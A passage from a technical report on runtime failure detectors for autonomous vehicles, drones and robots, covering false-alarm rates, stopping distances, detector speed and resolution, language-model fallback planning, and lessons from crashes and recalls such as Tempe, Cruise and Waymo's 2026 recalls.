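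Tuning the threshold on the threat the detector would later face worked best. Without that threat, adding the others did not help overall, since tuning on ordinary images alone did better on one summary measure and equally well on another. The other threats were too varied. They included odd-looking images that the network still classified correctly and almost invisible attacks that caused errors, and both blurred the boundary that the threshold was supposed to mark. The networks were again image classifiers, so the result is only a warning for engineers who plan to tune a road detector on whatever strange objects they have available.

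The measure that engineers optimise also matters. With F1, the tuning chose a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 attempts. Dang and colleagues had better results with the g-mean,

√(recall × specificity),

where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. But a g-mean of 0.90 can describe very different monitors. One might have a recall and specificity of 90% each, and another a recall of 82% and a specificity of 99%. At 25 frames a second, the first raises 2.5 false alarms a second and the second raises one every four seconds. A car can live with neither, so in practice the tolerable number of false alarms has to set the threshold.

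Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, calibrate their monitor on whole journeys instead of single frames, because frames from one journey are too alike to count as separate evidence. In the simplest case, if a threshold gives a timely warning in all of 19 recorded journeys with a failure, the chance of missing the failure in the next comparable journey is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee requires trial runs in the new conditions, so it doesn't cover a danger that nobody has recorded.

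### False alarms per hour

A camera that takes 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour. If the detector wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of them, it raises 90 false alarms an hour, or one every 40 seconds.

The FPR95 values in the earlier tables can't replace this rate, because they are measured per pixel. An FPR95 of 0.1% on 700,000 road pixels means 700 wrongly flagged pixels per frame on average. That average could come from scattered specks that a filter removes, or from a patch of 7,000 pixels in every tenth frame, which at 25 frames per second would be 2.5 false obstacles a second.

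Braking only when several consecutive frames raise an alarm prevents fewer false stops than it would if false alarms were independent, because a puddle that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually still looks like one 40 milliseconds later. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would have a probability of 0.001², and requiring two would cut the rate from 90 an hour to one every 11 hours. But if a false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 90 false frames form about 18 episodes an hour, each lasting five frames on average, and many of these episodes still trigger braking.

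| Consecutive frames required | Minimum added delay | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, 80% persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 90 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.04 s | 0.09 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.08 s | 0.00009 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.36 s | practically none | 2.4 |

Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames removes only about a third of the persistent alarms. The wait can also be longer than the delay in the table, because the detector has to flag the real obstacle in all three. If it has an independent 50% chance of flagging a distant box in each frame, it takes two frames on average to get one alarm and 14 to get three in a row. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost eight metres in 14 frames. If the misses also persist from frame to frame, the wait can be much longer.

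Counting dangerous episodes instead of frames gives a more realistic picture of how well a monitor works. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates RiskMonitor this way, using recorded drives and four end-to-end planners. RiskMonitor predicts whether a planner's path will come within a metre of another road user. It caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds.

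Xiong and colleagues point out that their 50 minutes of test driving cannot measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. Even if there were no false alarms in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6 an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour takes three hours without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in a thousand hours takes 3,000 hours without one.

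### Counting collisions with and without a monitor

Xiong and colleagues also connected RiskMonitor to the brakes in a simulator that generates camera images from real street recordings. The car starts braking at the first alarm and continues until it stops. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with 1,000 runs per column. The simple check brakes when the planner's own forecasts of other road users overlap its planned path.

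| Other road user | No monitor | Simple check | RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2 | 81.6 | 55.6 |
| Coming from the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

Assuming a perfect system would have had no collisions, RiskMonitor's Safety Gain is 0.402 and its Residual Hazard is 0.237. Its Availability Cost is unknown because every scenario in the simulator is dangerous. Braking too readily doesn't worsen a monitor's scores in such a test, so the results have to be read alongside the false-alarm rates from the recorded drives.

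RiskMonitor relies on the planner's internal data, so it is less useful when perception has failed. In the recorded drives, between 11% and 21% of the dangerous plans involved an object the planner had not detected. With the planner used in the simulator, RiskMonitor caught few of these plans at a false positive rate of 10%. A detector that checks the camera image could help most in these cases, but Xiong and colleagues did not test one.

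An alarm also has to reach something that acts on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model that reasons about its visual input in 24 reconstructed street scenes. Inserting a stationary car in front of the vehicle raised front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five. As the title indicates, the fault lay between perceiving the car and braking, so a better detector alone would not have stopped the vehicle.

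The response to a detected failure can also be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands as soon as its vision fails and comes down in trees or on a road. Their controller therefore plans every movement so that a safe fallback stays within reach. They tested it on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. Without such protection, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs in which rain began to fall.

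Evidence from real vehicles is thinner. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 whose camera-based anomaly monitor triggered an emergency stop for a person lying in its path. In a second round, this situation counted as known, and the monitor raised no alarm. That is safe only if the main system has learned to stop for the person by itself. The test was a demonstration and gives no collision rate.

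Collisions are also so rare in ordinary driving that they make a weak measure on their own. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared methods of choosing which parts of an image to examine closely, testing each on 465 simulated drives. The best method had two preventable collisions and the others had between five and eight, a difference that could be due to chance. Unnecessary hard braking was far more common, at about three times per drive even with the best method, and that method's advantage on this measure was statistically significant.

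None of these tests counts a moving vehicle's collisions with and without one of the segmentation failure detectors from the earlier sections. *Fail2Drive* (2026) has suitable routes for this experiment. It pairs ordinary simulated drives with drives that have the same location and traffic but add, for example, an unfamiliar obstacle or a wild animal crossing the street. Running both versions with the detector on and off would show how many collisions it prevents on the altered drives and how many needless stops it causes on the ordinary ones.

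## Can an alarm come early enough to be acted on?

An alarm prevents a collision only if the vehicle still has room to respond. At 100 km/h, a car has to detect a 20-centimetre box while the box covers only about six by six pixels. Detectors can now run fast enough on in-vehicle computers, but they do so by shrinking the image, which makes small, distant obstacles harder to find. A large language model can help choose a response to an unfamiliar scene, but it takes seconds to answer, and a fast vehicle must do something safe in the meantime.

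### From camera frame to standstill

A vehicle at speed v keeps that speed during the total delay τ, then brakes with deceleration a. Its stopping distance is

s = vτ + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 78 metres to stop, with 13.9 metres covered before the brakes act and 64.3 metres while braking. At 50 km/h, it needs 23 metres.

An object's width in pixels is the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real width, divided by its distance from the camera. With the LostAndFound camera's focal length of 2,300 pixels, a 20-centimetre cube at 78 metres is 5.9 pixels wide and covers about 35 pixels, too few to pass the obstacle track's 50-pixel filter. The cube covers 50 pixels at 65 metres, and a car can stop within that distance only if it is driving at about 90 km/h or less.

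By comparison, the fallen box in the earlier photograph covers 2,000 pixels. If it is half a metre wide and high, it is about 26 metres away, which is too close for a car travelling at 60 km/h to stop in time.

### How fast can a detector run on board?

De Martino and colleagues timed the patch-based detector PixOOD on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Even with the smallest DINOv2 encoder and images shrunk to 640 pixels wide, the original code took 234.7 milliseconds per frame, or about 4 frames a second. Most of that time went on the final scoring step, which ran on the CPU and handled the 19 classes one at a time.

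Moving the scoring to the graphics processor cut the time to 62.1 milliseconds. The final version looks up and interpolates scores calculated in advance for a grid of 200 by 200 input values per class. The whole pipeline is also compiled for the hardware and takes 13.3 milliseconds, or 75 frames a second. At 100 km/h, a car travels 6.5 metres during the original processing time and 0.4 metres during the new one. Neither time includes loading and normalising the image.

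The difference grows if the car waits for an alarm in three consecutive frames before braking. The table gives the longest delay in seconds, assuming that the detector flags the obstacle in every frame. The frame rate is 17 frames a second, as for the cameras in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). The brake delay comes from a simulation in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* by Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), where the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and 0.15 seconds to build up force.

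| Step | Original PixOOD | Accelerated PixOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next frame to be processed | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Process that frame | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Confirm in two more frames | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Brake delay | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1.29 | 0.54 |

A vehicle using the original version would therefore need about 100 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and one using the accelerated version about 79. With the accelerated version, the brakes account for most of the delay, so an even faster detector would shorten the stopping distance only slightly.

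Making a detector faster can also make it inaccurate. When de Martino and colleagues compiled the encoder in half precision on the Jetson, a standard attention routine became numerically unstable, and its output was almost nothing like the correct one. They replaced the routine. The original routine worked on a desktop graphics card, so engineers have to repeat the accuracy tests on the computer that will run in the vehicle.

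### The accuracy lost at low resolution

De Martino and colleagues measured the effect of image size on OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 real railway images with obstacles added by augmented reality. In the table, obstacle pixels are the positives and the results cover the whole image. The times are for the accelerated version on the Jetson.

| Encoder | Image width | AUPR (%) | FPR95 (%) | Milliseconds per frame |
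|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1,792 | 43.6 | 30.1 | – |
| DINOv2 | 896 | 46.8 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| DINOv2 | 640 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 13.3 |
| DINOv3 | 1,792 | 56.8 | 29.8 | – |
| DINOv3 | 896 | 24.9 | 45.6 | 50.9 |
| DINOv3 | 640 | 10.6 | 56.4 | 21.7 |

DINOv2 loses about seven points of AUPR when image width drops from 896 to 640 pixels. DINOv3 is the most accurate at full width but almost useless at 640 pixels, probably because its patches are larger. The researchers report no processing time for the widest images, but these contain four times as many patches as the 896-pixel images, so DINOv3 would probably need at least 0.2 seconds for each. None of these versions is accurate enough to control the brakes, since even the best FPR95 is about 30%.

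The loss on roads is unknown, because PixOOD's AUPR of 87.5% on LostAndFound was measured on images at their full width of 2,048 pixels, not in the configuration that runs at 75 frames a second. The loss could be large, because in a LostAndFound image shrunk to 640 pixels wide, the cube at 78 metres is less than two pixels wide and fills under 2% of a patch. It fills a whole patch only within about 10 metres, compared with 33 metres at full size. PixOOD may notice the cube before it fills a patch, but a car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop, so PixOOD would have to notice it at least that far away. Running the detector at full resolution on only the part of the image that shows the distant road might avoid some of this loss.

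### From a flagged pixel to an obstacle in the path

A flagged pixel gives the direction of an obstacle but not its distance. If another method supplies the distance ahead, Z, the sideways position is

X = (u − c)Z/f,

where u is the pixel's column, c is the column at the image centre and f is the focal length. For a pixel 60 columns right of the centre, a distance of 78 metres gives 2.0 metres to the right, so a car 1.8 metres wide that drives straight on will miss the obstacle. If the system wrongly estimates the distance as 30 metres, the obstacle appears only 0.8 metres to the right, and the car brakes for nothing.

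Stereo cameras measure distance from the shift in an object's position between two views. The LostAndFound cameras are 21 centimetres apart, so the shift is about 24 pixels for an object at 20 metres but only 6 pixels at 78 metres. A matching error of half a pixel changes the distance estimate by about 0.4 metres at 20 metres and 6 metres at 78 metres. Pinggera and colleagues used this camera pair to find obstacles only 5 centimetres high at 20 metres. Stereo also measures height, so it can rule out a flat piece of wood that a detector based on appearance alone might flag.

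Other equipment has a shorter range. Jagnandan, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots*, consider stereo unreliable beyond 5 to 10 metres. They instead estimate depth from a single image, using a network they say is useful up to 20 or 30 metres, which is still far short of 78 metres.

The system then has to check whether the obstacle lies in the vehicle's path. Pan and colleagues built a backup system that calculates the area a car's body will sweep along its planned route, out to the stopping distance plus a buffer, and ignores anything outside that area. The backup system uses lidar points, which already have a position in space. A camera alarm would need a distance estimate before it could be checked the same way.

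The shape of this area matters most in bends, where the corners of the car swing outside the path of its wheels. Pan and colleagues simulated drives at up to 30 km/h with an obstacle at the outer edge of the path. A parallelogram in front of the car eventually contained the obstacle in every run, but too late to prevent a collision in 36% of them. A strip traced by the car's rear corners missed the obstacle in 58% of runs. With the full swept area, the system always detected the obstacle and stopped the car in time.

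Obstacles that enter the path from the side are harder to avoid. In a second simulation, small targets crossed in front of the car, and 128,503 runs would have ended in a collision without braking. In 73% of these, it was too late to avoid the collision when the target first appeared in the car's path. The system ordered the car to brake in 76% of the rest, but this figure counts brake commands, not collisions avoided. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before the impact would have happened, and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. A system that ignores everything outside the path can't use the time when a camera could recognise a person at the kerb. If the model labels that person as a pole, a failure detector could recover some of that time.

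### Choosing a response

Hard braking can itself cause an accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, and a driver following one second behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², they collide 3.8 seconds after the front car starts braking, with a speed difference of 32 km/h. A needless alarm does little harm if the front car instead slows to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² and the driver behind does the same, because the gap shrinks by only about 8 metres.

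Slowing gently can help when rain or glare weakens the detector across the whole image. At 80 km/h, the stopping distance is 52 metres instead of 78, so the car can still stop for an obstacle that is closer and therefore appears larger in the image. Slowing gently doesn't help with a box 78 metres ahead, because the car would reach the box before it slowed to 80 km/h.

At high speed, steering round an obstacle takes less distance than stopping. Moving 1.5 metres sideways takes about 1.2 seconds if the sideways acceleration is 4 m/s². Including the half-second delay, the car needs 48 metres at 100 km/h. At 50 km/h, steering and braking take about the same distance. But steering requires free space beside the obstacle, and the only evidence of that space may be the labels that the detector has just flagged as possibly wrong.

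A minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping at the roadside, suits a lasting fault better than a single obstacle, because the car needs time to complete it and somewhere to stop. A car stopped in a live traffic lane is a hazard to others.

A remote operator can't respond in time to avoid an obstacle. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified scenarios. A car at 100 km/h travels 556 metres in that time. The paper also cites a study in which operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one. Once the car has stopped, an operator could still decide how it should continue.

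A simpler backup system can act much sooner. Pan and colleagues built one that can brake on its own and has its own lidar, so it can still detect an obstacle when a camera label is wrong. It still depends on the main system for the planned path, and they tested it only at speeds up to 30 km/h.

### Trains, drones and walking robots

The table applies the stopping formula to other machines, assuming a half-second delay and the LostAndFound camera for each. The speeds and braking rates are illustrative.

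| Machine | Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Width of a 20 cm cube at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 100 km/h | 1 m/s² | 400 m | 1.2 pixels |
| Car | 100 km/h | 6 m/s² | 78 m | 5.9 pixels |
| Drone | 36 km/h | 5 m/s² | 15 m | 31 pixels |
| Walking robot | 5.4 km/h | 2 m/s² | 1.3 m | 350 pixels |

For a train, resolution matters far more than processing speed. An extra 0.2 seconds of processing adds less than 6 metres to a stopping distance of 400 metres, while a cow 1.5 metres long is only about 9 pixels wide at that distance. The 640-pixel version of PixOOD therefore looks like a poor choice for a fast train. A train can't steer around obstacles, but the rails fix its path, which makes it easier to tell whether something is in the way.

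A walking robot can miss an obstacle in some frames and still avoid hitting it. When Jagnandan and colleagues tested their method on recordings from a four-legged robot, it flagged only 38% of the frames in which a collision was less than a second away, but it flagged 20 of the 22 obstacles at least once. About half of its alarms were false. That rate would be intolerable in a car on a motorway, but a robot at walking pace can usually stop or step aside without endangering anyone.

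### Fast alarms and slow reasoning

Harmless oddities set off some alarms, and a detector that measures only unfamiliarity can't distinguish them from hazards. A language model can often judge the situation better, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time spent on diagnosis may itself cause a collision. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) address this in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* with AESOP, which combines a fast detector, a slow language model and a planner that accounts for the language model's delay.

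The fast detector lists the objects in view. A small language model converts the list into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. AESOP compares this embedding with those from earlier, uneventful operation and raises an alarm if even the closest ones are too different. These steps can run about 19 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin.

When an alarm goes off, a description of the scene is sent to a larger language model, which selects whether to carry on or switch to one of several prepared fallbacks. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A car at 100 km/h would travel 86 metres in the first case and 524 metres in the second.

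AESOP's planner keeps the fallbacks available during the wait. It plans a route to each one and makes all the routes start with the same movements, for as long as the language model might take to respond. A delivery drone that could divert to a car park or a field therefore stays within reach of both, usually by slowing down. In one test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the language model correctly let the landing continue.

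In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model chose. The group's earlier planner, which ignores the wait for the model's answer, did so in 23% of cases, and a planner that looked for a route only after the danger was confirmed did so in 15%. These percentages don't measure whether the model chose correctly. In a separate test on text descriptions, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was right about 90% of the anomalies. The simulation also assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, half the average time measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

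The fast detector can also raise too many false alarms in new places. In simulated driving, a version that used CLIP image embeddings wrongly flagged 5% of normal scenes when it had stored examples from the test routes. The rate rose to 57% when the examples came only from other routes.

FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does most of its slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal flight, it uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to mark possible landing places in about 6 seconds. Another model lists possible hazards, such as high temperatures or people nearby, in 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, FORTRESS takes 0.011 seconds to check a place for these hazards and 1.3 seconds to plan a route. A drone can often hover for that long, but a car at 100 km/h would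 travel another 36 metres.

Other machines can also wait safely. Christensen and colleagues developed a similar system for boats, in which a vision-language model picks a cautious manoeuvre or holds the boat in place until an operator takes over. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds scored nearly as well on scene understanding as slower ones. For household robots, *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes a fast model that stops the robot at once if it detects immediate danger and sends unclear cases to a slower model. While everything looks safe, the fast model checks only one frame a second, which would be too few for a car.

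*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tests a vision-language model that takes about half a second per check on a powerful desktop graphics card. In video clips from a British driving-theory practice site, the model caught 77% of the hazards but also flagged 47% of the normal clips, and 38% of its alarms were correct. Compressing the model to 4-bit numbers had worked well on still images, but on video it cut the share of hazards caught to 11%.

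Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 80% precision and 90% recall, and report that the system meets the precision target. They got that result with the compressed model on still images, and they rule out using that version for video. They say the system must not be a car's only safety layer until it also meets the recall target.

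## What do real crashes, recalls and safety rules demand of a detector?

In the best-documented crashes and recalls, a wrong label in a camera image was rarely the whole problem. Some vehicles detected the hazard but responded badly, and others misread a scene in which every object may have been labeled correctly. Companies often leave the cause out of their recall filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these failures a pixel-level detector would have caught. The main safety standards require manufacturers to address perception errors, but none sets a detection rate for wrong labels.

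### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under the trailer of a lorry turning left across its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found in its 2017 report that Autopilot was not designed to identify a vehicle crossing the road ahead and did not identify this one. The car neither braked nor warned its driver. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

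The car's failure was one of perception, and there was plenty of time to correct it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimated that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At 119 km/h, the car covered about 230 metres in that time, more than twice the 108 metres it needed to stop according to the formula used earlier.

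It is less clear that a detector based on the camera image would have raised an alarm. Tesla stated that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. If a segmentation model had labelled the trailer as sky, a resynthesis detector would have drawn bright sky in its place and might have found little difference from the camera image. Another sensor would have been a better check, but the car's radar didn't help either. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that the radar ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign to avoid needless braking.

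### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. "Other" was the software's label for an object it could not identify.

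| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
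| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors had detected her early enough, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and started predicting her path again. It therefore never recognised that she was steadily crossing the road, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

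When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, its planner made things worse by delaying any braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because the system often raised false alarms.

An error map would have added little, since "other" already meant that the software could not identify the object. A check on how often the label changed could have been more useful. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the label had changed at least four times and the car was still 52 metres away. At its speed of 72 km/h, the car could have stopped in about 43 metres, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². But if the same one-second hold had delayed the alarm, the car would have needed 63 metres.

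Nobody has published how often labels flickered like this on harmless objects, so the false-alarm rate of such a check is unknown. The Nation Thailand reported that the NTSB's probable cause was that the backup driver was visually distracted and failed to monitor the road and the automated system.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

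Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the collision for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over after this kind of side impact. The woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible in a wide-angle side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs, but after the impact it neither classified nor tracked her.

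This is the crash in which a pixel-level detector would most plausibly have helped, because a camera showed a person whom the software had lost track of. The detector would have needed to work on a distorted side view of two legs, whereas the road benchmarks described earlier use ordinary forward views. The car's response to an alarm would have mattered just as much. The safe response was to stay still. Pulling over is a common minimal-risk manoeuvre, but a car that did so whenever its detector raised an alarm would have dragged her in the same way.

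Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated in its filing that, without new software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test set of a few hundred images could not reveal a failure that rare.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, later reported a related weakness to NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). A stationary Zoox vehicle could lose track of a person lying right next to it and then drive off. Zoox noted that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, but that system would help only if the person was lying there because of a collision.

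### What went wrong in the 2026 recalls

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA. The table gives the vehicle counts for five recalls in 2026. The counts for the first three come from the filings, and those for the two in November come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes the recall documents.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Where the fault lay |
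|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May | 3,791 | a car slowed but did not stop for a flooded road | response |
| Waymo, July | 3,871 | cars entered freeway construction zones | recognition, priorities or both |
| Zoox, July | 105 | a car drove into heavy smoke at a fire | detection, response or both |
| Waymo, November | 4,488 | cars entered closed freeway lanes | recognition and response |
| Waymo, November | 4,488 | a car lost sight of an officer directing traffic | probably tracking or planning |

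The recall counts show how many vehicles ran the software, not how many failed. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 vehicles for November. The construction-zone filing gives the same figure, so the reporter may have copied it from there.

The flood recall is the clearest case of a vehicle failing even though its detector worked. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the empty car detected water it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed. A second alarm about the same water would have helped only if it had triggered a different response. As a stopgap, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

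The construction-zone recall covers 13 events. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six cars in Phoenix in April did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says the cars in May gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear whether they had recognised it.

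The difference determines whether a detector could have helped. If the segmentation model had labelled the cones as road, a good error map would have flagged them. But if it had correctly labelled both the cones and the asphalt behind them, a perfect error map would have been blank. The car had to infer that a row of cones closes the lane, and no single pixel contains that information. An anomaly detector might have flagged each cone as an obstacle, but the car could still have steered between two of them.

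Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, and a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in one. An uncertain alarm is suited to triggering this kind of slowdown, because the car slows even when it is unsure. Waymo had installed the new software on all its driverless cars by 29 June.

The June update did not end the problem. According to Rivers, Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the last three came after another software update. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and response. Neither article gives the distance driven on freeways, so the counts don't show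 whether the June update lowered the rate.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways in November and that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

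The other November recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. A pixel-level detector could not have restored the missing information. If a van blocks the view, "van" is the right label for those pixels, and the car has to remember that an officer is standing behind it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a similar problem of interpretation, in which a Waymo tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the freeway to hold back traffic. The Waymo could have labelled every pixel of the police car correctly and still misinterpreted the manoeuvre.

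Smoke is a better candidate for a camera-based alarm. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that an empty vehicle entered a fire scene on 20 June. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put out cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with help from a remote operator. Smoke has no class in Cityscapes and no firm outline, so an alarm for the whole image would suit it better than a detector tuned to find tyres and boxes on asphalt, which might do badly.

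The strongest cases for finding individual obstacles are a little older. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes Waymo's recall of the software in 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had counted 16 such collisions since 2022, none with injuries. A chain across a driveway is thin and hard to distinguish from the road behind it, and the Mask2Former detectors also missed some thin obstacles. In 2024, Waymo had recalled 672 vehicles after one hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", which understated the harm of hitting it. If the pole was labeled correctly, a detector that looks for wrong labels would not have caught that mistake.

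Other recalls were unrelated to what the cameras saw. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles over wrong predictions of how another car would move (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the remedy failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo deployed it.

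### The empty cause field

The "Description of the cause" field is blank in all three of the 2026 filings on floods, construction zones and smoke. Zoox told NHTSA that it had investigated the root cause from 22 June to 8 July and discussed root causes with the agency, but its filing does not include the result. Waymo told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes, but its filing does not include them either.

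None of the three public filings identifies which sensor or network failed, or gives the confidence of the failed output. These details are important for designing a detector, and the companies may have given them to the regulator in private. The words "may not detect and respond" would fit a segmentation failure, such as the camera network labelling an obstacle as road. They would also fit failures elsewhere in the system, such as a filter removing the obstacle as noise or the planner ignoring it.

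Recalls also cover a selective sample of events. If a vehicle mislabels a box but happens to miss it, there is no collision and probably no filing. Recalls can therefore show that response failures are common among reported events, but not how common segmentation failures are on the road.

### How often do unknown objects cause crashes?

The best figures for human drivers concern debris. *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris* (Brian Tefft, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2016) estimated that debris played a part in more than 200,000 crashes recorded by US police from 2011 to 2014. These crashes injured about 39,000 people and killed more than 500. They accounted for a little under 1% of recorded crashes in those years and about 0.4% of crash deaths.

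About two thirds of the debris crashes involved something that had fallen from a vehicle, such as an unsecured load or a worn part. In some, the object must have come off just ahead, leaving no time for any detector to react. About 37% of the deaths happened after a driver swerved to avoid an object, which is a reason to be cautious about steering in response to an alarm.

Animals are a larger problem than debris. A 2008 study that the US Federal Highway Administration prepared for Congress reported about 300,000 recorded collisions with wildlife a year, or roughly 5% of all recorded crashes. Tefft's figure for debris works out to about 50,000 a year. Deer are familiar to human drivers, but Cityscapes has no class for them.

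Police recorded about one debris crash for every 60 million miles Americans drove in the four years that Tefft studied, when they drove about 12 trillion miles in total. A robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 180 million miles without a debris crash to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was lower. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because robotaxis in cities meet different debris than lorries do on motorways, and police records leave out many minor crashes.

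No equally useful rate exists for automated vehicles. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and state what the vehicle hit, using categories such as "animal" or "other fixed object". These categories don't show whether the vehicle's software had a class for the object or labelled it correctly. A planning error after perfect segmentation could therefore produce the same crash report as a segmentation failure.

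### What the standards require

Car makers have long used ISO 26262 to manage malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a broken wire. But the software in Tempe failed to predict the pedestrian's path because its design was inadequate, not because anything malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022 and known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

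The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | a plain dry road | an odd-looking building that the model handles correctly |
| Hazardous | a fallen box that the model labels as road in testing | the same kind of mistake on an object nobody thought to test |

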